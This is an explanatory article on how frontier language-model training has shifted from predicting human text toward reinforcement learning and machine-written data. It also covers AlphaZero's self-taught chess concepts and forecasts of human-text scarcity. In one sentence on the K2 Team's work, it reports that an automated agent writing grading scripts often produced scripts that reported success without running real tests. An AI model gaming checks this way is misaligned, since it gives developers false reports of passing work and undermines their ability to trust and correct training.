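# The shift of frontier AI training from human text toward reinforcement learning and synthetic data

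## How a language model is trained and how the share of human text is counted

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behavior depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Until 2024, developers used nearly all their training computation on predicting text that people had written. Since then, they have used a growing part of it on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely, and on synthetic data, which is training text written by a model.

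The shift away from human text could affect how models represent the world internally. Training mostly on human writing favors representations that match categories people use and can name. Whether this influence weakens as human writing becomes a smaller part of training depends first on how small that part now is, and its measured size varies a good deal with what is counted.

### The training stages

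Few developers describe the whole sequence in public. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did so in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which came with the data, code and intermediate versions of six models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, of which some 23.6 billion do work on any given token. (It is a mixture-of-experts model: a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks.)

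Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The network learns to predict each token of a very large corpus from the tokens before it. The K2 flagship's corpus contained 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. A model gains most of its knowledge and its command of language during this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had little training in following instructions.

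Mid-training, or continued pretraining, keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, increased the length of text the model can process at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000, and mixed in records of models using tools. Other open projects use fewer tokens at this stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists 7.1 trillion and about 100 billion. Mid-training can overlap with the next stage. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the developers of the MiniCPM model mixed fine-tuning examples with pretraining text during mid-training.

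Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on requests paired with good responses. The model learns to predict the response, and the developers mask the request so that it contributes nothing to the loss. The fine-tuning set in *Rufus-Air* (2026) holds 9 million such samples and 44.5 billion tokens. The K2 Team used two other companies' models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write both the tasks and the solutions.

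Masking has started to appear in mid-training too. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) tried training on everything in its records of tool use, including the file dumps and error logs that the tools returned. The final model scored about 10 percentage points lower on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, so the paper went back to predicting only the model's own turns.

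In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own actions instead of copying text. A verifier (a program, test, answer key or grading model) scores what the model did, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of its flagship model this way, for search, office work, tool use, science and instruction following, then merged them and fine-tuned the result again. Developers order these steps differently, and they call fine-tuning and RL together "post-training".

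### The loss and its cost in computation

The quantity that pretraining reduces is the average surprise per token:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 in natural-log units, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. The K2 flagship's loss averaged 0.98 over the last thousand steps of its pretraining. If that figure is also in natural-log units, as is usual, it corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.38 on the correct token.

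Researchers describe how this loss falls with size by a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 and that *Fast and Simplex* (2025) restates:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because what people write is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's finite size and by the finite amount of training data.

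Training takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP). *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of models, derives the factor of six. Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters, so the K2 flagship's pretraining took about 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The team's dense 32-billion-parameter model took about twice that, despite having less than a tenth as many total parameters, because it uses all of them on every token and was trained on 21.9 trillion tokens.

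The 6ND rule leaves out the compute used to relate each token to earlier ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) omits it because it stays small while the context is shorter than about twelve times the network's width. For the K2 flagship, that limit is about 74,000 tokens. Pretraining at 8,000 tokens is well below the limit, but mid-training at 512,000 tokens and very long RL attempts exceed it, so 6ND will understate the compute they use.

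### One step of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most widely copied RL method for language models. The settings in the company's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) show what one GRPO training step involves.

The model takes 32 questions and writes 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each, 512 in all. A program scores every rollout. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one; for code it runs a set of tests; and it gives credit for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Each rollout then gets an "advantage", its score compared with those of its 15 siblings:

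Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been +3.87, so rare successes get more weight. The update raises the probability of every token in the above-average attempts and lowers it in the below-average ones. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including tokens from a mistake that the model later corrected.

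GRPO limits how much each update changes the model in two ways. It caps how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of an output, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the current model every 400 steps. GRPO is appealing mostly because it uses fewer computing resources than its predecessor, PPO, which needs a second network of similar size to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead.

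If all 16 attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as *RePO* (2025) points out. So with pass-or-fail scoring, the model has to succeed at least occasionally before RL can improve it. *The data black hole at the center of AI* concludes from this that RL is a kind of synthetic data generation, in which developers use computation to find good attempts and then train the model to predict them. The essay adds that good attempts are only possible after large amounts of human expert work. This description is useful but incomplete, because GRPO also makes bad attempts less likely, which has no counterpart in ordinary text prediction. Either way, the model writes the text it is trained on. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RL directly from a base model for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

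### Why human text should pull a model toward human concepts

The K2 Team describes a document as a data set in which each token is the label for the context before it. In human text, people chose all the labels.

In hospital notes, a physician's judgment that a patient has sepsis determines much of what follows, including the blood cultures, the antibiotics and the transfer to intensive care. A network that represents one variable, roughly whether this is a sepsis case, lowers its loss on all of those later words. Another way of sorting patients might fit their biology better, but representing it would lower the loss very little because no physician used it to write notes. Since the network has a limited number of parameters, the writers' own categories are the most efficient way to predict what they wrote.

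This argument is about what training rewards, and the effect could be weak even if the argument is right. A model could also learn concepts that no person shares, because any regularity that helps prediction lowers the loss, including ones no writer had in mind, such as the way a particular website lays out its pages. The argument does support a pull toward human concepts as long as the model is trained to predict human writing. RL has no such built-in preference, so it would favor the other way of sorting patients if that led to better-scoring treatment plans.

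### Three channels of human influence

The text a model predicts is only one of the ways in which people shape it.

The language in which a model reasons also comes from human text. Current models write out a chain of thought before answering, and they use the words they learned in pretraining, even during RL, when they are not training on human text. A score on the final answer doesn't reward them for continuing to write this way. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. For the model it meant to release, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language and accepted slightly worse performance.

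People also choose the tasks and how they are scored. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that laboratories recruit people with science doctorates to write hard questions and the rubrics that grading models use. The K2 Team built its coding tasks from merged pull requests, which are changes that programmers proposed and a project accepted, and used 38,000 of them for RL. Each one reflects human judgment about what needed fixing. These tasks convey much less of human thinking than text does, because requiring code to pass a test constrains the outcome but not how the model approaches the problem. DeepSeek's paper presents this as an advantage, arguing that imitating human reasoning caps performance and rules out "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways."

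Machines can also supply the judgments used to score a model's responses. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses and used an earlier DeepSeek model to judge which response in each pair was better. The K2 Team used an automated agent to write the grading scripts for coding tasks. In early runs, the agent often produced scripts that reported success without running any real tests.

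### Human-text share

The human-text share is the fraction of training that consists of predicting text people wrote. It covers only text, and it means little unless the unit of measurement is stated.

A hypothetical developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and then 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for RL. The pretraining corpus is 60 percent human text and 40 percent machine-written text, measured in tokens. Every pretraining token takes about the same amount of computation, so predicting human text takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40 percent of the 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used in all of training.

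| Unit | Share on human text |
|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 60% |
| All tokens, pretraining and RL | 44% |
| All training compute, in FLOP | 40% |
| All GPU time, if RL uses the chips half as fully | 30% |

The 44 percent figure is based on the assumption that an RL token takes about eight operations per parameter, two to generate it and six to learn from it, and it leaves out the compute used for grading. The half in the last row is illustrative, but RL tends to look larger, and human text smaller, when measured in GPU time than in FLOP. This is because a model generates text one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory for each token. Nvidia's H200 can do about 200 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, according to a comment under the forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*. The chip is therefore idle much of the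 time unless the developer runs a great many rollouts in parallel. Mixture-of-experts models make this worse because each expert processes only a fraction of the tokens.

The human share also depends on what counts as human text. The K2 Team reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in a corpus of 22 trillion, which would make about 55 percent of the corpus human. But the corpus also includes public web data, about three quarters of which is rephrasings, translations and question-answer pairs that models wrote from human pages. The team probably counted this text as human, because the synthetic reasoning, instruction and behavior categories alone make up about 45 percent of the mix from which it derived its final mix, and 45 percent of 22 trillion is about 10 trillion. A stricter count would put the human share below 55 percent. Neither count is obviously wrong, since a rephrased page keeps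 its writer's facts and most of the writer's categories but loses the wording.

Laboratories seldom publish how much of their training text is machine-written or how they divide compute between pretraining and RL. Outsiders estimate compute from hardware, model size or benchmark scores. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of three and its "speculative" ones, which include GPT-4's, to within a factor of about thirty. In the hypothetical case, an error of up to a factor of three either way in the RL compute alone would put the 40 percent share of human text anywhere between 24 and 51 percent.

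## Game-playing systems trained without human games, and the concepts found inside them, 2016 to 2025

Board games provide the clearest case so far of AI reaching expert level without human examples. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a champion Go program using a database of human games, and within about two years it had built a stronger one trained without them. Researchers later searched the chess-playing version of the second program for concepts that human players use and found some, which suggests that such concepts don't come only from human data.

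### From human games to self-play

Go is hard for computers because the possible continuations multiply so fast. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) puts the number of legal moves at about 250 per position in Go, compared with about 35 in chess. The program it describes, AlphaGo, used two kinds of network to keep the search manageable. A policy network gave each legal move a probability, so the search could concentrate on likely moves. A value network estimated who would win from a position, so the search could stop before the end of the game.

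DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate human experts, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. In positions it had not seen, the network picked the expert's move 57.0 percent of the time. This is the same kind of training as language-model pretraining, with moves in place of tokens. DeepMind then improved a copy of the network by RL, playing it against earlier versions of itself and rewarding wins. The improved copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original.

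AlphaGo nevertheless used the imitator to suggest moves, because it worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on the single best one. The RL copy generated the games used to train the value network. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

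AlphaGo Zero used no human games. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe it, a single network with random initial parameters outputs both the move probabilities p and the value estimate v. In each position the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network, and counts how often the search tried each move. The resulting proportions, π, usually favor better moves than p does. The program plays against itself in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

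l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term brings the value estimate closer to the actual result, and the last keeps the parameters θ small. The middle term has the same form as the pretraining loss of a language model, but the labels come from the program's own search. A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn improves the labels. Because π assigns probability to several moves, the network also keeps some of the variety that AlphaGo had learned from human games.

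The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. If a game lasted about 200 moves, the program evaluated roughly a thousand positions in its searches for every position it trained on, so computation replaced the human games. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

That score overstates the benefit of dropping human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. For a fairer comparison, the team trained a second network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves with 60.4 percent accuracy, better than the self-taught network did. It also played better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. The experiment compared pure imitation with RL, so it couldn't show whether starting from human games does lasting harm to a system that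 goes on to RL.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, because it used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human moves. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat it 89–11. The match still didn't isolate the effect of starting from human moves, since AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed input features.

AlphaGo Zero's games gave the first hints about its concepts. During training it discovered several standard corner sequences that professionals play, and it later came to prefer previously unknown variations. Silver and colleagues also recognized territory, influence and the life and death of groups of stones in its play. Beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training. This evidence comes only from its moves, though,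 and a program could play a standard sequence without representing anything like the idea a professional has in mind.

Later in 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that all earlier strong chess and shogi programs had combined a different kind of search with rules of thumb written for the game, and AlphaZero beat them without such rules. Each game still needed its own trained network, because a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

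### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Chess players have names for many of their ideas, and programmers had already written formulas for a good number of them. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, could therefore look for specific concepts in AlphaZero's network. Earlier studies had found recognizable concepts in image and language networks, but people had supplied the data for those networks and often the categories too, whereas AlphaZero had learned without human data or categories.

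The team treated a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. "Has both bishops" returns 1 or 0, and "mobility" returns a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, which adds up scores for features such as material, king safety, threats and space. The team wrote another 116, including forks, pins and many features of pawn structure.

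To look for a concept, the researchers fed the network positions from human games and recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers of this kind with 16,384 activations each. They then fitted a linear probe, which estimates the concept as a weighted sum of one layer's activations z:

c ≈ w · z + b

Fitting the probe minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights w. The penalty drives most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the layer. A more powerful probe might learn to compute the concept on its own, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero.

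The researchers scored each probe on positions it had not seen:

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. Yes-or-no concepts had a similar scale, on which random guessing scores 0. The researchers fitted and scored probes for every concept, at every layer and at many points during training. They also fitted probes to the raw board, to find out what the network had added, and to random numbers, to check that a probe couldn't fit just anything.

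Probes found many of the concepts in the network. After 64,000 of the million training steps, probes for Stockfish's total score, which combines all its judgments about a position, reached an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. The same probes had done very badly early in training. Many other concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results.

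Concepts that needed more computation appeared in later layers of the network. Probes for whether a player could capture the enemy queen became more accurate over the first several layers, as the network computed the available moves. Probes for whether the opponent threatened checkmate kept improving through all the layers. The network had evidently learned to look at least one move ahead by itself, even though AlphaZero has a separate search for this.

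Some concepts, such as threats and Stockfish's measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces, were readable in the trained network's early layers and then faded. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or they may have stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a different kind of network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the center were readable with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. The paper describes the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". That may be right, but a probe's accuracy could also drop if the deeper layers encoded familiar concepts in a more complicated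 way.

McGrath and colleagues could not read a few concepts at any layer or any stage of training. Most of these concepts involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same color as a bishop. The researchers suspect that their method caused the failures. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so information about them may be spread over many activations, and the method's penalty on weights makes such information hard to recover.

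The team examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 where the probe overestimated White's position, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search follows an exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for them.

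A successful probe shows only a correlation. The network might hold some other quantity that usually rises and falls with king safety, and it might not use that quantity to choose moves. The researchers partly addressed this by trying to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from human concepts. Material alone predicted the estimate well early in training, and king safety, mobility and threats began to matter from about 32,000 steps. By 128,000 steps, the piece values implied by the estimates were close to those that beginners learn from books. This evidence is still correlational, but it links the concepts to the value estimate, which AlphaZero uses in play.

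Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, reached similar conclusions by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he saw the probe results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had a crude sense of material, the one at 32,000 had a solid grasp of it, and later versions improved most in judging attacks on the king.

AlphaZero's choice of openings, however, developed differently from that of human players. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 begin with the king's pawn moving two squares, and players later adopted a wider range of first moves. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves equal weight and then narrowed them down. Separate training runs also ended up favoring different moves. Against the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs strongly favored the reply known as the Berlin defense, and the other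 two favored the older reply of moving the rook's pawn. Human theory regards the two replies as about equally good, so although the rules of chess seem to have fixed the general concepts, some choices between moves seem to have depended on chance.

### Concepts that human games lack

Probes can only find what the researcher thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead started from AlphaZero's choices and looked for concepts that might explain them (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025).

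They took positions in which AlphaZero's search had compared a best line of play with inferior ones, and recorded the network's activations along each line. A concept was a direction in the space of activations, a vector v, that separated the good line from the bad ones:

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ contains the activations at a given step of the best line, and z⁻ contains those at the matching step of an inferior line. The condition requires the concept to be more strongly present along the best line. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favors a vector that involves few activations. Because the method used whole lines, it could find plans that unfold over several moves, which a single position might not reveal.

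This procedure produces many vectors, most of which may not mean anything, so the team tested whether each one could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly displayed the concept. They kept the concept if the weaker version then chose the full program's moves more often in new positions of the same kind.

The researchers next filtered the concepts for novelty. They collected the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on human games, found the main directions in which each set varied, and tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set of directions separately. A concept counted as new if it could be rebuilt with less error from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This is a reasonable measure of what is uncommon in human play, but it doesn't quite establish that no person has had the idea, since a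 grandmaster may understand a plan well and seldom have a chance to use it.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first chose moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally chose moves in new positions that involved the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
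|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, and their average score rose from about 24 to about 47 percent. The percentages are consistent with tests of only 12 positions for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, who would then have solved just one more position on the second test. The study also describes no control group that studied strong but ordinary play between the two tests. A grandmaster who learned only that the surprising move is usually the right one would probably have improved too. The result makes it plausible that people can learn ideas from AlphaZero that are rare in their own games, but it is weak evidence about how much they learn or whether it helps them win.

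### Why chess favors shared concepts

AlphaZero's overlap with human thinking can't come from human text or human games, because it trained on neither. It most likely comes from the rules of chess, which are the same for people and programs. A queen can reach more squares than a knight, and an exposed king makes losing more likely, so keeping track of these things helps any player predict the winner. Some human concepts are therefore useful enough that a learner can develop them from the task alone.

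It is much less clear how far this extends beyond chess. The rules of chess are short, never change during play, and determine exactly who has won. People made those rules and developed their concepts by playing under them for centuries, so AlphaZero and human players worked on the same small problem with the same goal. Physicians' categories, however, depend partly on the available treatments and tests and on how hospitals organize their work. A system rewarded only for patients' recovery would be less likely to rediscover those categories than AlphaZero was to rediscover the value of a queen.

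People also shaped AlphaZero through means other than game records. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge built into AlphaGo Zero, including the rules, the scoring method and a network designed around the board's grid. These compact facts about the game contain no advice on how to play it, but they defined the problem before training began.

Nobody has measured what share of AlphaZero's knowledge the human concepts cover. An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation in Stockfish's score unexplained, and it doesn't measure what else the same layer represents. In the search for new concepts, the teaching test removed every concept that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples. Both studies would therefore have missed any concepts AlphaZero uses that people have never named and that can't be taught this way.

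## The limited supply of human text and the turn to machine-written pretraining data, 2022 to 2026

AlphaZero could play as many training games as its developers had computation for, but a language model that learns from human writing depends on a supply that grows slowly. Developers have increasingly added text written by other models. Much of that text restates pages that people wrote, so how much this reduces human influence depends on how developers produce it.

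### Forecasts of when human text would run out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the stock of public human text with the amount developers were likely to want. The first version projected that high-quality text would run out by 2026 (Fortune, 2024). A 2024 revision moved the median date to 2028, after developers had learned to use their existing text better, partly by training on it several times.

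To estimate the stock, the researchers multiplied the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page, about 7,000 bytes, and assumed roughly four bytes per token. After accounting for the uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then adjusted the estimate, judging that developers could use only 10 to 40 percent of web text without hurting performance, and that repeated passes over the same text could be worth three to five times as much as a single pass. In what appears to be its latest estimate, Epoch AI, where most of the researchers worked, put the resulting "effective" stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

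For demand, the researchers averaged two projections. One continued the historical trend, in which the largest datasets had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year and had reached about 10 trillion tokens. The other started from the expected growth in computation. Training takes about 6ND operations, and the most efficient use of a fixed budget is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20 and

D = √(20C / 6)

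where C is the training compute in FLOP. The projected demand meets the stock between 2026 and 2032. At that point a training run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 400 trillion tokens. Developers often "overtrain", giving a model more tokens per parameter than is efficient so that it is smaller and cheaper to run. The researchers calculated that overtraining by a factor of five would bring the date forward by about a year.

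The window has now opened, but the disclosed training runs are far below the limit. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models, each trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. If datasets had kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2024, the largest would now hold nearly 60 trillion. The leading laboratories may be on that trend, but they don't publish their figures.

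The supply of good text is smaller than these totals, however. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open datasets, holds about 130 trillion tokens. If 10 to 40 percent of that is usable, developers who rely on it have about 13 to 52 trillion tokens. Poolside's pool of unique text, which includes synthetic text, held about 27 trillion. The company found that its first data mix repeated the most valuable parts too often, and it responded partly by having a model rephrase text at scale. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes pretraining at the leading laboratories as shifting from being limited by compute to being limited by data. The paper's experiments take this shift as their premise and use models of at most 2 billion parameters, so they can't confirm it.

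Some of the shortage comes from how developers collect text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), by the Alice AI Team at the Russian search company Yandex, describes a search for web pages that would help a model answer a set of factual questions. Of the most useful pages, 41 percent were missing from the team's raw collection, and its filters had discarded another 24 percent. The pages were picked for a particular test, so the percentages won't hold for the whole web, but they suggest that better crawling and filtering could still add useful human text.

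Villalobos and colleagues considered other sources of text. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Social media and private messages contain on the order of a quadrillion tokens each, but training on them would violate their writers' privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. OpenAI's models were reportedly already writing 100 billion words a day, about 36 trillion a year, which helps explain why developers turned to machine-written text.

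### How developers make synthetic pretraining text

Microsoft's Phi models were early evidence that text a model composes from a prompt could be useful for pretraining. Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model released in 2023, was trained mostly on synthetic textbooks. According to *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company Pleias, Phi-1.5 matched the scores of much larger models. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues imitated the method in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). They took keywords from random web pages and had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters of about 450 tokens for various audiences, often with exercises.

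A chapter written this way doesn't have to agree with any document. Kang and colleagues report that the developers of Phi-4, a later model in the series, thought such text was particularly good for teaching reasoning but acknowledged that it had limited factual grounding and could increase hallucination. Composed text also tends to be repetitive. *It's All Training* attributes this to using a single template, and notes that later Phi models again included curated web pages.

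The K2 Team tried to avoid repetition by varying several attributes of each prompt independently, which gave about 66 billion possible prompts for programming tasks alone. The team checked the results by compressing them, since repetitive text compresses better, and *K2-Horizon* reports that the final data compressed much like natural web text and code. Compression detects repeated wording well, but it could miss the same idea expressed in different ways.

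Rephrasing uses a model to rewrite existing documents. WRAP, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewrites web pages in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. Nvidia applied similar prompts on a much larger scale in its Nemotron-CC datasets. It first rephrased only the best pages. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it then rephrased pages one quality level lower from 110 web snapshots taken between 2013 and 2025, adding 2.1 trillion tokens. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI also used rephrasing for its Kimi K2 model, to present the same knowledge in varied forms.

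*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gives an example of rephrasing. The original passage states that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703 and that it was Russia's capital until 1918. In one version a guide tells this to tourists on a riverboat, and in another it appears as an entry in an old chronicle. The rephrasing keeps the founder and both dates, but the model added the boat and the guide and produced most of the wording.

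Some corpora are entirely synthetic. Pleias built one, SYNTH, from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some other documents, such as recipes. One model writes questions about a passage, and the developers control six attributes of each question, including difficulty, style and the kind of person asking. A second model receives the question, the passage and a related passage from elsewhere, and writes reasoning and an answer. In a fifth of cases, the intended response is a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so that a model trained on the data doesn't learn to answer everything confidently. According to *It's All Training*, this process turned about 80 million tokens of source text into almost 80 billion tokens of training text.

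Developers have also started to put reasoning traces into pretraining, including some from models such as DeepSeek-R1 that learned to reason through RL. When a new model learns to predict these traces, it imitates steps that RL made more likely in the older model. RL can therefore influence a training stage that looks like ordinary text prediction in compute accounts. The K2 Team generated reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems, and problem-solving text with explicit reasoning makes up nearly 17 percent of its corpus. The team hopes that a base model with a wider range of behavior will be better prepared for RL, which can reinforce only what the model sometimes does.

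The K2 Team doesn't check most of these solutions. *K2-Horizon* argues that an error such as 2 + 2 = 5 is one wrong token among many correct ones, so discarding the whole solution would waste good training text. This seems right for an isolated error, but it is less convincing when the rest of the solution builds on the error, because the later steps are then consistent with something false.

### Disclosed shares

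Only some developers publish enough to calculate a share.

| Model | Text counted | Machine-written part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four *K2-Horizon* models (2026) | 22 trillion tokens | About 10 trillion | About 45% |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 20-trillion-token mix | Over 8 trillion generated | About 40%, if the mix includes all of it |
| Pleias' Baguettotron (2026) | SYNTH, almost 80 billion tokens | All | 100% |
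| *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) | About 2.5 trillion tokens newly drawn from Common Crawl | 2.1 trillion rephrased | Over 80% of the addition |
| Yandex's Alice AI LLM 235B (2025) | Several trillion tokens of continued pretraining | Augmented factual text only | 5–10% |

The figures for Trinity Large come from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). The American company Arcee AI trained the model on 17 trillion tokens sampled from the 20-trillion-token mix.

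The percentages aren't comparable, even between the first two rows. Most of Trinity's synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion tokens, is rephrased web pages. The K2 Team's synthetic text also includes rewrites, but more than a third of it is problem-solving text with explicit reasoning.

A developer that uses shared datasets can train on a good deal of machine-written text without generating any of it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. About 70 percent of its corpus comes from Nvidia's Nemotron collections, which contain both original and rephrased text.

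### Which mixtures help

Kang and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison, training more than a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. Either rephrased pages or synthetic textbooks made up 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent of the training data, and ordinary web text made up the rest. They measured the models' loss on human text from 14 areas of a standard collection and from Wikipedia.

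At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Textbooks alone did clearly worse than web text, and a mix with 67 percent textbooks also did worse. At 33 percent, textbooks began to help after about 20 billion tokens.

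A finer search put the best share of rephrased text at around 30 percent, but this figure is rough because the search tried 20 percent and 50 percent and nothing in between. The best share of textbooks was often below 5 percent for small models and budgets. The best share of rephrased text rose slightly with the data budget and fell slightly with model size, so it's hard to say what it would be for a large model trained on a lot of text.

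The study's baseline was unfiltered web text. Rewriting a messy page in clear English achieves some of what filtering does, so developers who already filter heavily may gain less than a factor of five to ten. The largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters, whereas Trinity Large has 400 billion, so the result may not hold at that scale. Loss on human text also may not reflect abilities that developers want synthetic data to improve, such as solving long mathematics problems.

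Using a larger model to rephrase text didn't reliably produce better training data. Kang and colleagues compared rephrasing by versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 8-billion version beat the smallest, but the largest was no better than the 8-billion version and was consistently worse at encyclopedia-style rewriting. Perhaps most of the value is already in the source page and a competent rewrite is enough to bring it out, but the experiment didn't test this.

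Yandex's experiments address whether rephrasing is better than simply reading the same page again. The team took encyclopedia pages that it knew contained the answers to a factual test, and continued training a model on different versions of them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gives these scores:

| Training text | Score on factual test |
|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 59.5% |
| Questions and answers only | 59.6% |
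| Rewrites only | 61.8% |
| Originals and questions | 62.7% |
| Originals and rewrites | 64.1% |
| Originals, questions and rewrites | 66.4% |

Training on rewritten text worked better than repeating the originals, and training on both worked better still. This result agrees with the advantage Kang and colleagues found for mixtures, and it comes from a test of knowledge instead of a measurement of loss.

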